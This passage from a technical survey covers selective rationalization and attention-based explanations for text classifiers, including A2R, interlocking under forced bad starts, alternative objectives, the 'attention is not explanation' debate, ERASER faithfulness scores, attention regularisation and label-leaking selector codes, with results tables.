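With soft attention, the predictor reads all the sentences at once, each scaled by a weight α. Let θ*(α) be the best predictor for those weights and L*(α) its loss. The second theorem in the paper is that L* is convex, so that every local minimum is also a global one, if three conditions hold:

1. For every fixed predictor, the loss is μ-strongly convex in α. This means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, μ.
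2. A predictor trained for different weights α′ does only slightly worse on α: L(α, θ*(α′)) − L(α, θ*(α)) ≤ (l/2) × the average squared distance between α and α′.
3. The curvature is at least as large as the constant in that bound: μ ≥ l.

The proof compares two effects of mixing two sets of weights, a distance d apart, in proportions β and 1 − β. The upward curvature puts the mixture's loss below the straight line between the two sets' losses by at least μβ(1 − β)d²/2. But using one predictor instead of a separate one specialized for each set raises the loss by at most lβ(1 − β)d²/2. If μ ≥ l, the reduction is at least as large as the increase. Hard selection gets no such reduction because it averages losses after the predictor has made its predictions, while attention averages the inputs beforehand.

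The curvature condition is hard to meet. If a two-class predictor adds up the weighted evidence from three sentences, many different weights give the same total and therefore the same loss, so the loss is flat in some directions. Yu and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions may be impossible to verify in practice. They prove convexity separately for a special case in which the predictor is powerful enough to reach the lowest possible loss and the word or sentence vectors all point in different directions.

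The special case also shows why a convex loss doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Scaling a vector doesn't change its direction, so a powerful predictor can recognise every sentence with a nonzero weight. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give the same loss as 0.1 and 0.9, so training doesn't favour the strong sentence.

With a less powerful predictor, the loss may even be lowest when the weak sentence gets more weight than the strong one. Suppose the predictor can use the strong sentence fully at a weight of 0.3, but the weak sentence adds nothing until its weight reaches 0.7. Using both sentences gives a lower loss than using either alone, so the loss is lowest at weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and a reader who took the top-weighted sentence as the rationale would choose the weak one. Yu and colleagues sketch a loss curve of this kind, with its minimum on the side of the less informative sentence.

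Sparse attention, which gives some words a weight of exactly zero, brings the problem back. The predictor gets no input from a zero-weight sentence and doesn't learn to use it, so giving it weight wouldn't lower the loss. Sparsemax has an exact gradient, but it is zero for that sentence's score as long as the score stays below the threshold, because a small increase doesn't change any of the weights.

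### A2R: a soft predictor for training, a hard one for use

Yu and colleagues designed A2R (attention-to-rationale) to combine the smoother training of soft attention with the guarantee of hard selection. The selector produces one set of attention weights, which the system uses twice. A soft predictor reads the whole text through the weights, and a hard predictor reads only the top-weighted part. The two share a recurrent network and have separate output layers. They train as follows:

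hard predictor: minimise hard loss + λ × disagreement

selector and soft predictor: minimise soft loss + λ × disagreement

The hard predictor's loss sends no gradient to the selector. The selector learns from the soft predictor, which takes every sentence as input and so can still learn to use a helpful sentence that the selector has neglected. After training, the system discards the soft predictor and keeps the hard one.

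The disagreement term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each predictor's probabilities with the average of the two. If the soft predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and the hard predictor gives it 0.6, the average is 0.75 and the divergence is 0.063. If they agree, the divergence is zero. Without this term, the selector could learn weights that work for the soft predictor but rank the wrong sentence first. The term raises the loss for such weights whenever the top sentence leads the hard predictor to a different answer. The system worked reasonably well for any λ between 0.1 and 2.

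### Tests that force a bad start

To test A2R, Yu and colleagues deliberately caused interlocking in systems that select one sentence from a beer review. The first sentence is usually about appearance. It contains the gold rationale for smell in only 0.5% of test reviews, and for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth) in 0.2%.

In the "Skew" tests, the predictor trained on first sentences alone for 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data before normal training began. In the "Biased" tests, each first sentence began with an added comma or full stop, chosen to match the label 70, 75 or 80% of the time. The table gives token F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 and, in brackets, the percentage of reviews where the system picked the first sentence.

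| Test | Smell: 2016 system | Smell: A2R | Palate: 2016 system | Palate: A2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew10 | 61.5 (14.5) | 69.2 (10.4) | 5.5 (63.9) | 45.5 (27.5) |
| Skew15 | 49.3 (31.2) | 51.7 (35.7) | 1.3 (83.1) | 27.7 (58.0) |
| Skew20 | 11.0 (80.5) | 46.3 (41.5) | 0.6 (100.0) | 0.6 (97.0) |
| Biased0.7 | 63.4 (12.6) | 69.0 (12.2) | 47.3 (24.3) | 50.1 (18.8) |
| Biased0.75 | 52.3 (25.3) | 60.5 (20.9) | 0.6 (100.0) | 47.9 (22.0) |
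| Biased0.8 | 3.4 (99.9) | 53.2 (29.8) | 0.6 (100.0) | 43.5 (29.6) |

In the smell test with the longest skewed start (Aroma-Skew20), A2R scored 46.3 and the 2016 system scored 11.0. When punctuation matched the label 75% of the time (Palate-Biased0.75), A2R scored 47.9 and the 2016 system scored 0.6. A2R recovered in most cases where the older system did not.

Classification accuracy would hardly have revealed the problem, since on Palate-Biased0.75 it was 80.0% for the 2016 system and 82.8% for A2R. Even without gold rationales, someone could have noticed that the older system picked the first sentence of every review. Checking where the selections fall in the text is therefore an easy precaution.

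A2R failed on Palate-Skew20, even when Yu and colleagues set λ to 0 so that the selector learned from soft attention alone. The F1 was 2.2 and the system picked the first sentence 97.3% of the time, although the theorem implies that soft training shouldn't interlock. They suggest that the predictor's gradient had saturated, meaning that the predictor was already so confident that almost no training signal remained. A convex loss is little help when the gradient is that small. The shared recurrent network may also have contributed, since training the hard predictor on first sentences also shaped the soft one.

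### Ordinary reviews

Without a forced bad start, A2R's advantage was smaller. On beer reviews, its F1 was 72.9 for appearance, 70.0 for smell and 58.0 for palate, compared with 72.8, 65.9 and 51.0 for the 2016 system. The pattern fits the theory, because on smell and palate the 2016 system chose comments about the beer overall in more than 20% of reviews during the first seven training passes. Yu and colleagues saw no serious problem of this kind on appearance, where the two systems scored about the same.

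On film reviews, A2R scored 34.9 and the researchers' version of the 2016 system scored 24.1. ERASER's version of the 2016 system, which used BERT, scored 32.2. The average lengths in the paper imply that selecting every word would score about 32, so 34.9 is still a weak result. The researchers also used the annotations to set limits on how much text and how many separate phrases a system could select without a heavy penalty.

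Later comparisons are less favourable to A2R. *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability* (Hu and Yu, 2024) lists earlier published results in which A2R scored lower than the 2016 system on palate (57.4 against 65.5) and hotel location (43.1 against 47.1). A2R scored higher on smell and on two other hotel aspects, so its advantage seems to depend on the setup.

### Keeping the predictor's view wide

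Other researchers have kept the usual objective of predicting the label from the rationale alone, but tried to stop the predictor from specialising too early. Folded Rationalization (FR), a 2022 system, uses one encoder for both selector and predictor. The selector reads the full text, so the shared encoder keeps learning from words outside the current rationale. Hu and Yu report an F1 of 52.9 for FR on Palate-Skew20, where A2R failed completely.

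Their own system, G-RAT, scored 59.0 on the same test. It trains a separate soft model on the full text and uses it as a guide. Early in training, the selector learns to imitate the guide's word scores, to which the system adds random noise. As training continues, these scores influence the selector less, and the predictor increasingly learns to match the guide's predictions.

Hu and Yu also tested a spoiled selector. They trained it to keep or drop the first word according to the label, so that the mask itself gave the answer away, and stopped once this signal reached a chosen accuracy. These are the F1 scores on palate:

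| Accuracy of the hidden signal | 2016 system, rebuilt | FR | G-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 | 26.5 | 62.1 |
| 65% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 59.6 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50.4 |
| 75% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Every system failed when the signal was strong enough, but G-RAT failed much later than the others. In the last row, G-RAT still classified 86.9% of reviews correctly.

Forced bad starts leave open whether interlocking matters in normal training. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, offer some evidence that it does. They split the selector's loss into two parts:

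loss = uncertainty about the label given the rationale + predictor's misfit on that rationale

In the two-sentence example, a predictor that fits the weak sentence has a loss of 10 on the strong one. If a well-trained predictor would have a loss of 1 there, the other 9 comes from the predictor's poor fit to that sentence. The selector receives only the total, so it rejects the more informative sentence.

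Liu and colleagues then tracked a standard hard selector on beer reviews. Its selections varied widely at first, but after about 100 passes through the data they changed by only about 4% from one training step to the next, or roughly two words per review. The predictor was therefore learning from a very narrow range of rationales. Choosing words completely at random gave it too little signal to learn from. As a compromise, they make small random changes to the selected rationale, so that the predictor also learns from similar ones. This improved rationale quality by up to 6.6% on six datasets. It can only help if the best rationale is close to the current one, which is plausible when the selector has missed a word but less so when the best rationale is a different sentence.

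*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) addresses how the selector can turn meaningless words into signals. In one experiment, a predictor trained on a random 10% of each review reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real evidence. The first predictor's high accuracy didn't carry over to validation reviews, which suggests it had memorised accidental patterns.

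The remedy adds an attacker, a second selector that looks for words that push the predictor towards the wrong class. If the predictor has learned that a selected full stop means "positive", the attacker can select full stops in negative reviews. The predictor then learns to give both classes equal probability on whatever the attacker selects. This training could also weaken the predictor's response to real evidence, because some reviews contain both praise and criticism. According to the paper, positive words appear more often in positive reviews, so the predictor should still give the positive class a probability of at least 0.75 when it sees them.

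With the attacker, F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8 on beer appearance and from 33.5 to 47.1 on hotel service, with about 10% of the text selected. Those text experiments used a single random seed. When some of the same researchers averaged five seeds with about 15% of the text selected, the gains on these datasets were only 0.6 and 0.3 points.

### Training a new predictor for every selector

FRESH avoids interlocking by never sending the predictor's training signal back to the selector. GenSPP, introduced in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (Ruggeri and Signorelli, 2024), keeps that feedback but trains a new predictor from scratch for each selector, so no predictor has already adapted to another selector's choices. It starts with a population of random selectors, freezes each one while training its predictor, and scores the pair on classification and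 on how short and unbroken the rationales are. It then combines and randomly alters the better selectors to make the next generation.

Training a new predictor for each selector makes the comparison between selectors fair, but it doesn't make the objective convex, because the concavity theorem already assumes a fully adapted predictor. GenSPP can escape a poor corner because its search can jump between distant selectors instead of moving downhill in small steps.

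On HateXplain, the hate speech dataset, GenSPP reached a token F1 of 42.6, compared with 36.2 for G-RAT, the best of four other systems. Its classification F1 was lower, at 69.7 against 73.9. GenSPP also learned to select nothing in posts without hate speech, a sensible choice that systems cannot make if they must select a fixed share of every text.

The researchers also tried spoiled selectors like those of Hu and Yu. FR's token F1 fell from 31.2 to 7.2, while GenSPP still reached 42.8. The test was unequal because only one selector in GenSPP's starting population was spoiled. A GenSPP run took about 78 minutes, compared with 4 for the other systems, even though the posts had at most 30 tokens and the networks were small. It is unknown whether GenSPP would work for long reviews or large transformers.

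### Replacing the usual objective

A more radical remedy is to stop rewarding the selector for how well the rationale alone predicts the label. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) instead looks for a rationale such that, once it is known, the rest of the text gives no further information about the label. In practice, predictions from the rationale should match predictions from the full text.

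Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, turn to the words left behind. Their selector looks for the part of the text whose removal changes the label probabilities most:

maximise KL(prediction from full text, prediction from remaining text)

Suppose a beer review praises both look and taste, and the task is to predict the rating for look. Good-looking beers often taste good, so the comment on taste alone might give "positive" a probability of 0.70. Under the usual objective, selecting that comment gives a loss of 0.36, much lower than the 0.69 for an irrelevant sentence, and training can get stuck there. Under the new objective, selecting it scores zero, the same as the irrelevant sentence, because removing it doesn't change the prediction as long as the comment on look remains. Selecting the comment on look scores 0.20 if removing it lowers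 the probability from 0.95 to 0.70.

On six datasets, this improved agreement with human rationales by up to 10.4% over several recent competitors. It should also make interlocking less likely, since the predictor reads everything outside a short rationale, which is most of the text. But the objective doesn't ensure that anyone could classify the text from the rationale alone. One way to check would be to train a separate predictor on the extracts, as FRESH does.

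In *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025), Liu and colleagues drop the label from the selector's loss altogether. The predictor's encoder turns a rationale into a list of numbers, and the selector tries to make the length of that vector, its norm, as large as possible:

selector's loss = −log(norm of the encoded rationale)

The idea comes from research on unfamiliar inputs, which tend to produce small norms because they don't match what a network has learned to process. The norm also keeps growing as a rationale becomes more complete, whereas the usual loss levels off. The predictor still learns from the labels. These are average token F1 scores over five runs, with about 15% of the text selected:

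| Dataset | Usual objective | Norm | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

The combination did best on all four. Liu and colleagues explain that the usual objective gives a stronger signal early on, when the selector has found little of the rationale, and the norm gives a stronger one later.

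With BERT and about 10% of the text selected, the norm method scored 49.9 on appearance, compared with 34.3 for A2R and 25.2 for the 2016 system. The size of its lead is uncertain because the older systems' scores come from another paper, and *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* cites that same paper for an A2R score of 25.9 instead of 34.3.

These gains aren't direct evidence that the new objective cures interlocking. The norm depends on what the predictor has learned, so a predictor stuck on weak sentences could give those sentences large norms and better, unfamiliar sentences small norms. The new objective mainly addresses incomplete rationales. Much of the evidence for replacing the usual objective also comes from one research group and the same beer and hotel reviews. Ruggeri and Signorelli rejected those datasets because they found overlap between training and test data, small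 test sets and only one annotator per text.

Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Explanations*, doubt that any selector trained without gold rationales can avoid misleading clues. In their example, a selector picks the remark that a film "received a lukewarm response" as the rationale for a negative review. The remark predicts the label but isn't the reviewer's own reason. Their method treats as misleading any run of three or more selected words that annotators didn't mark, and trains the predictor to ignore such runs. The method therefore needs gold rationales for some of the texts.

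In 2026, Dai and Goebel still trained both their teacher and student models with the usual objective. The teacher's targets don't depend on the student's predictor, so they could move the student away from a poor choice, unless the teacher has also settled on one.

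## Whether soft scores show what the classifier used

Soft scores are an unreliable guide to what a classifier used, especially when they come from attention. A word with a low score can still affect the decision, and a high score at one position may reflect information from a different word. A hard mask prevents the classifier from reading the words it removes, but it doesn't show why the selector kept the others, and the selection can itself reveal the label. Some newer designs train a classifier on the full text and make its soft scores match its behaviour, which reduces both problems but doesn't guarantee that low-scoring words had no effect.

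### Why a high weight can point to the wrong word

The classifier applies attention weights to lists of numbers that already mix information from across the text. DeYoung and colleagues consider this mixing the likely reason attention weights are often unfaithful.

The phrase "superb acting in this film" shows the effect of mixing. The weights below come from the earlier example, and the two rows of evidence describe two imaginary classifiers.

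| | superb | acting | in | this | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Evidence without mixing | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence after mixing | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Each classifier takes the weighted average of its evidence and converts it to a probability with a sigmoid. Both give the phrase a high probability of being positive (0.91 without mixing and 0.92 with it). Swapping the weights of "superb" and "film" lowers the probability to 0.64 without mixing, but only to 0.90 with it, because mixing has moved much of the information from "superb" into the position of "film". The swapped weights would point a reader to "film", although the classifier would have had little evidence if the writer had left out "superb".

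### Rearranging the weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that real classifiers often behave like the second one. They used eight classification datasets and two question-answering tasks, and drew their firmest conclusions about recurrent networks.

In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed well with each other, but attention often didn't correlate with them. Next, they changed only the attention weights in each trained network. In one test they shuffled the weights at random. In another they searched, text by text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction almost the same. They found such weights easily for many texts, and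 concluded that standard attention doesn't provide meaningful explanations.

The shuffling result is less surprising than it sounds. A two-class prediction depends on one number, and the average IMDB review in these experiments has 179 tokens, so many different sets of weights produce the same weighted average.

### Deleting words from the attention layer

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran an easier test of attention. They asked only whether the weights show which inputs to the attention layer matter, and ignored any mixing before that layer. They trained classifiers on question topics and on film, product and business reviews, with five or ten classes. Then they set chosen attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. For example, removing the largest of the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 leaves 0.6 and 0.4.

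Attention did reasonably well in tests that removed one item at a time. Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random item did, and the exceptions were mostly near-ties. But the difference in effect was often close to zero even when the weights differed by 0.4, and in most texts removing the top item didn't change the predicted class.

Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention weight until the predicted class changed, which should take few removals if attention ranks the items well. They repeated the test with items ranked by gradients. For 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on more than half of the test texts. For all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking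 did. In some models that applied attention to individual words, the predicted class did not change until almost all the words were gone. A rationale made of the few highest-weighted words would have been misleading for those models.

The most useful comparison for choosing a classifier is between models that mix information across the text to different degrees. Decisions changed late with a recurrent network, which spreads information across the whole text, and much earlier with a convolutional network, which mixes only nearby words. They changed earlier still with no mixing, and in that case attention ranked the items about as well as gradients or better.

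Less mixing costs some accuracy. For models with attention over words, these were the accuracies:

| Mixing before attention | Yahoo Answers | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 75.5 | 49.1 | 56.6 | 62.3 |
| Nearby words | 73.1 | 48.2 | 54.4 | 60.7 |
| None | 72.3 | 45.4 | 50.2 | 58.2 |

Restricting the mixing to nearby words lowered performance by only 0.9 to 2.4 points, which may be acceptable in exchange for more informative weights. Bujel and colleagues applied the same idea to transformers by encoding each sentence of a film review separately.

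### The reply: an explanation or the explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about weak correlations but objected to the rearranged weights. A network learns its attention together with its other parts, so imposing new weights on each text after training doesn't show that a trained model would produce them. They also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only possible one.

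Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest is to train the same network with equal attention weights on every word. On two news datasets, this hardly lowered F1 (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934). Learned attention weights improved performance so little on these datasets that they dropped both as evidence for either side.

Another test trains eight copies of the network from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies from that change alone. Attention varied little on SST, a set of short film-review sentences, but a lot on hospital records of patients without diabetes. The rearranged weights for those records are therefore less surprising.

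For a third test, they trained a simple network that processes each word separately and gave it fixed attention weights from elsewhere. If the original network's attention weights are arbitrary, they shouldn't help the simple network. For the fourth test, they produced rival weights more fairly, by training a complete second model to make similar predictions with different attention. The table gives F1 for the original recurrent network and for the simple network with each kind of weights.

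| Dataset | Recurrent, attention | Recurrent, equal weights | Simple, equal weights | Simple, its own weights | Simple, weights from recurrent network | Simple, rival weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

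The simple network did better with the borrowed attention weights than with weights it learned itself on all four datasets, so the borrowed weights do contain information about which words matter for the task. The rival weights did much worse on three datasets, and on SST and IMDB they did worse than equal weights. On the anemia records, however, they worked just as well as the original weights, so this test gives no reason to prefer either set as the explanation.

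The reply shows that attention isn't arbitrary, but the simple network is a different model from the recurrent one. Its success shows that the weights favour words that are useful for the task, though the recurrent network may have relied on other words. This matters less if one only needs good candidates for a rationale. FRESH (Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace, 2020), for example, doesn't need its scores to be faithful. The simple-network test requires only document labels, so someone without annotated rationales can run it.

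### ERASER's faithfulness scores

ERASER compares attention with gradients and LIME on seven datasets. The table shows comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the top-scoring words lowers the classifier's confidence.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
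| Movie Reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

On film reviews, attention scores matched human rationales best, but removing LIME's top words affected the classifier more (a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.129 for attention). DeYoung and colleagues take such results to suggest that attention can be plausible without being faithful. Attention isn't plausible on every dataset, though. On FEVER, it matched human rationales slightly less well than random scores did, and its comprehensiveness was almost the same as theirs.

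LIME has an advantage on comprehensiveness because it gets its scores in a similar way, by hiding words and recording the change in output. Gradients don't have that advantage, but they still beat attention on all seven datasets. LIME also had the best sufficiency on every dataset except Evidence Inference. Lower sufficiency is better, and on e-SNLI attention scored 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random words.

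Attention had high agreement scores on Evidence Inference (0.506) and BoolQ (0.525), even though removing its top words had almost no effect on either dataset. Tied weights, the explanation suggested earlier for Evidence Inference, are a more likely cause than training the attention layer on gold rationales. On BoolQ, ties would give an area of about 0.537, close to the reported score but not identical. The appendix to ERASER doesn't explicitly rule out training on gold rationales, but it describes the soft classifier as essentially the predictor from the hard system, and DeYoung and colleagues mention rationale labels only for training the selector. Attention trained on gold rationales should also have beaten random scores on FEVER, which it didn't.

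### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use attention more cautiously, but they haven't agreed on what it explains. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists attempts to make attention more faithful, such as sparser weights. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone should worry about attention when other methods measure importance directly. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the 2019 debate relied mainly on experiments, and cites later work arguing that the answer depends on the task.

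Both views are still common. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) presents the words with the highest attention as the model's rationale. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) treats attention only as a sign of where information flows. It studies language models told not to use a certain word. Among the hardest cases, the share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it didn't, and the share on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. Attention therefore couldn't explain why some attempts failed.

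Attention regularisation trains a model's attention to match human rationales by adding a penalty for the difference between them. It needs human rationales, so it can't be used on unannotated data, but it is a good test of whether changing attention changes what a classifier relies on. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes earlier results as varied.

In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained some models to attend to the words people had marked. They also added a control that earlier studies lacked, training other models to attend to the same number of random words, mostly ones that nobody had marked. They used BERT and the newer DeBERTa for sentiment, hate speech and stance detection (deciding whether a text is for or against something).

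Attention regularisation often improved classification, especially with only 100 or 200 training examples, but random words often helped as much as human rationales. Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that the regularisation penalty acts as noise and prevents the model from memorising its training data. To check, they shuffled the labels so that there was no real pattern to learn. BERT began to memorise the examples after about 100 training steps without the penalty, and DeBERTa after about 70, but neither did so when the penalty was applied with either human rationales or random words.

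Herrewijnen and colleagues also applied SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, to 100 test texts per dataset (21 for stance detection). Models whose attention was closer to human rationales did not have SHAP scores closer to those rationales. SHAP may have missed a subtle change, but they cite a 2025 study by Ferreira, Titov and Aziz with similar results for other methods.

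Human rationales had a clear advantage when the training data contained a misleading clue. The researchers changed the punctuation in some of 500 film reviews so that positive reviews had exclamation marks and negative ones had question marks. They tested on ordinary reviews and on reviews where the punctuation pointed to the wrong label. The table shows F1 for BERT with one version of the penalty, averaged over three runs.

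| Training reviews with the clue | Test reviews | No penalty | Random words | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | ordinary | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 25% | misleading punctuation | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 50% | ordinary | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 50% | misleading punctuation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | ordinary | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 75% | misleading punctuation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

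When 75% of the training reviews contained the punctuation clue, human rationales raised BERT's F1 on ordinary reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, so it had learned more from the words. But it still followed misleading punctuation almost every time. Training had pushed its attention towards words people had marked, so anyone viewing its attention weights could easily see a sensible explanation for a decision that depended on question marks. Under another version of the penalty, DeBERTa did better on misleading punctuation, with an F1 of 0.37, compared with 0.20 for random words and 0.05 without a penalty.

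### When the choice of words gives away the label

Hard selection would have exposed the punctuation problem if the selector had kept the question marks, because the reader would have seen them. Its own weakness is that the selector processes the whole text, so it can predict the label itself and pass it to the classifier through which words it keeps.

Suppose every review contains both "the" and "is". The selector keeps only "the" when it classifies a review as positive and only "is" when it classifies it as negative. If the selector is right 95% of the time, the predictor learns to predict "positive" whenever it receives "the". If the selector classifies "the plot is thin but the acting is superb" as positive, the rationale is "the". The exclusion guarantee still holds, because the predictor received no other word. But if the writer changed "superb" to "dreadful", the selector might keep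 "is" instead, and the prediction would change because of a word outside the rationale.

Training can favour this code. Suppose the predictor is right 85% of the time when given an honest rationale of three words. If its probabilities match its success rates, its average cross-entropy loss is 0.42 with honest rationales and 0.20 with the code. The code also uses fewer words, so a length penalty favours it further.

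*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* calls this the problem of the dominant selector. Two results covered earlier suggest the risk is real. Jacovi and Goldberg could often predict the 2016 system's decisions from its masks alone, and when Hu and Yu trained a selector to signal the label, accuracy stayed high while the rationales were useless. Neither result shows how often selectors learn to signal the label in normal training. Some of the information in a mask may also be harmless, for example if the selector tends to choose longer passages from negative reviews.

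DeYoung and colleagues claim that hard selection is inherently faithful, provided that the selector and predictor are independent. Separate networks don't meet this condition if they are trained together, as in the example, because the predictor can still learn the selector's code. In FRESH, the selector never receives feedback from the predictor, so training doesn't reward it for developing a code.

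Someone without annotated rationales can check for a code by giving the selected words to a classifier trained only on ordinary full reviews. If the selected word were "the", that classifier would do no better than guessing. A new predictor trained on the extracts wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would learn the code too. Poor accuracy isn't proof of a code, though, since a classifier trained on full reviews may do poorly on any short fragment.

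A 2019 design called the three-player game is meant to prevent codes during training. It adds a second predictor that guesses the label from the words the selector left out, and rewards the selector when that predictor fails. If the selector keeps only "the" and leaves out "superb", the second predictor succeeds and the selector loses the reward. This pushes the selector to include the real evidence, but it could still also include a code.

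### Masks that explain a full-text classifier

The rationalized transformer predictor, which Brinner and Zarrieß introduced in 2024, removes the reason for a code by changing what the predictor learns from. One transformer does everything. In a single pass over the full text, it predicts the class and also gives each word a mask value between 0 and 1 for every possible class. Training has three parts:

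1. The model learns to classify the full, unaltered text.
2. For the correct class, the system makes two altered copies of the text. One fades out the words with low mask values and the other fades out the words with high ones.
3. The same model classifies both copies. The mask values improve if the first copy still leads to the correct class and the second doesn't.

The altered copies train only the mask, not the classifier, so the classifier can't learn from them that "the" means "positive". Because the mask weakens words gradually instead of removing them, the gradient is exact and training needs no random masks.

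The masks also favour whole phrases. For each word i, the model outputs a strength wᵢ and a reach σᵢ, and the mask value of word j combines the influence of all the words:

mⱼ = sigmoid( Σ wᵢ × exp(−d(i, j)² / σᵢ) )

where d(i, j) is the distance between the two words. Suppose "is" has a strength of −1, which alone would give it a mask value of 0.27. If the next word is "superb", with a strength of 4 and a reach of 2, it adds 4 × exp(−1/2) = 2.43. The mask value of "is" rises to sigmoid(1.43) = 0.81, so the phrase stays together.

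The next table gives the film-review results from the 2025 version of the paper. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are averages over 19 rationale lengths, from 5% to 95% of the text, so they aren't comparable with ERASER's figures. Shapley sampling estimates each word's contribution by adding words in many random orders.

| Method | Classification F1 | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
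|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | 0.227 | 0.238 |
| LIME | 0.965 | 0.005 | 0.603 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.965 | −0.029 | 0.827 |
| 2016 hard selector, rebuilt | 0.930 | −0.024 | 0.210 |
| Three-player game | 0.955 | 0.003 | 0.354 |
| A2R | 0.955 | 0.109 | 0.320 |
| Rationalized transformer predictor | 0.975 | −0.029 | 0.851 |

The words the hard selector picked were enough to support its decisions, but removing them had less effect than removing random words had on an ordinary classifier. This is because the rest of the review contained plenty of evidence that the selector hadn't picked, which is consistent with the exclusion guarantee. The test also puts hard selectors at a disadvantage, because their predictors are trained on extracts and don't normally receive the leftover words. The three-player game improved comprehensiveness, as expected from its design.

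The rationalized transformer predictor had the best scores, and it needs only one pass per text, while Shapley sampling needs hundreds. Part of its lead was predictable because its training rewards masks that let the classifier predict the correct class from the rationale alone but not from the rest of the text, which is nearly what sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure. On INAS, a set of biology abstracts, it again had the best comprehensiveness (0.697 against 0.587 for Shapley sampling), but its sufficiency was worse (0.088 against −0.012).

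The effect on classification seems small. In the 2024 version of the paper, the model's F1 on INAS was 0.710, compared with 0.748 for an ordinary classifier, but Brinner and Zarrieß had used the rationales to choose which version of each model to keep. In the 2025 version, the model scored 0.777 and the ordinary classifier 0.776. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute such differences largely to chance variation between training runs.

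The classifier reads every word, so the design can't guarantee that low-scoring words had no effect on the prediction. Brinner and Zarrieß also acknowledge that word scores can't fully describe how a model reasons.

### Training the classifier to fit its explanation

*UNIREX* also keeps a full-text classifier, but it adjusts the classifier to suit the rationale. An extractor scores the words, the system takes the highest-scoring ones at several rationale lengths, and training minimises

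task loss + α × faithfulness loss + β × plausibility loss

The faithfulness loss is low when the classifier does well on the rationale alone and badly on the text without it. The plausibility loss measures disagreement with gold rationales. The choice of top words has no usable gradient, so the faithfulness loss changes the classifier and only the plausibility loss directly trains the extractor. (In one variant the two share most of their parameters, so each loss affects both.)

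Without gold rationales, the extractor has nothing to learn from, and *UNIREX* allows a fixed scoring method to replace it. Using integrated gradients as that method, *UNIREX* beat the best competing method that didn't train on gold rationales by 9.2% on a combined score for faithfulness, plausibility and classification. With gold rationales, it beat the best comparable method by more than 30%.

An experiment on SST shows how far a classifier can adapt to a given rationale. The researchers replaced the extractor with different fixed choices of words and trained the classifier to depend on them.

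| Words used as the rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.171 | 0.327 | 94.05 |
| Gold rationale | 0.232 | 0.249 | 93.81 |
| Reverse of the gold rationale | 0.242 | 0.357 | 93.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 | 92.97 |

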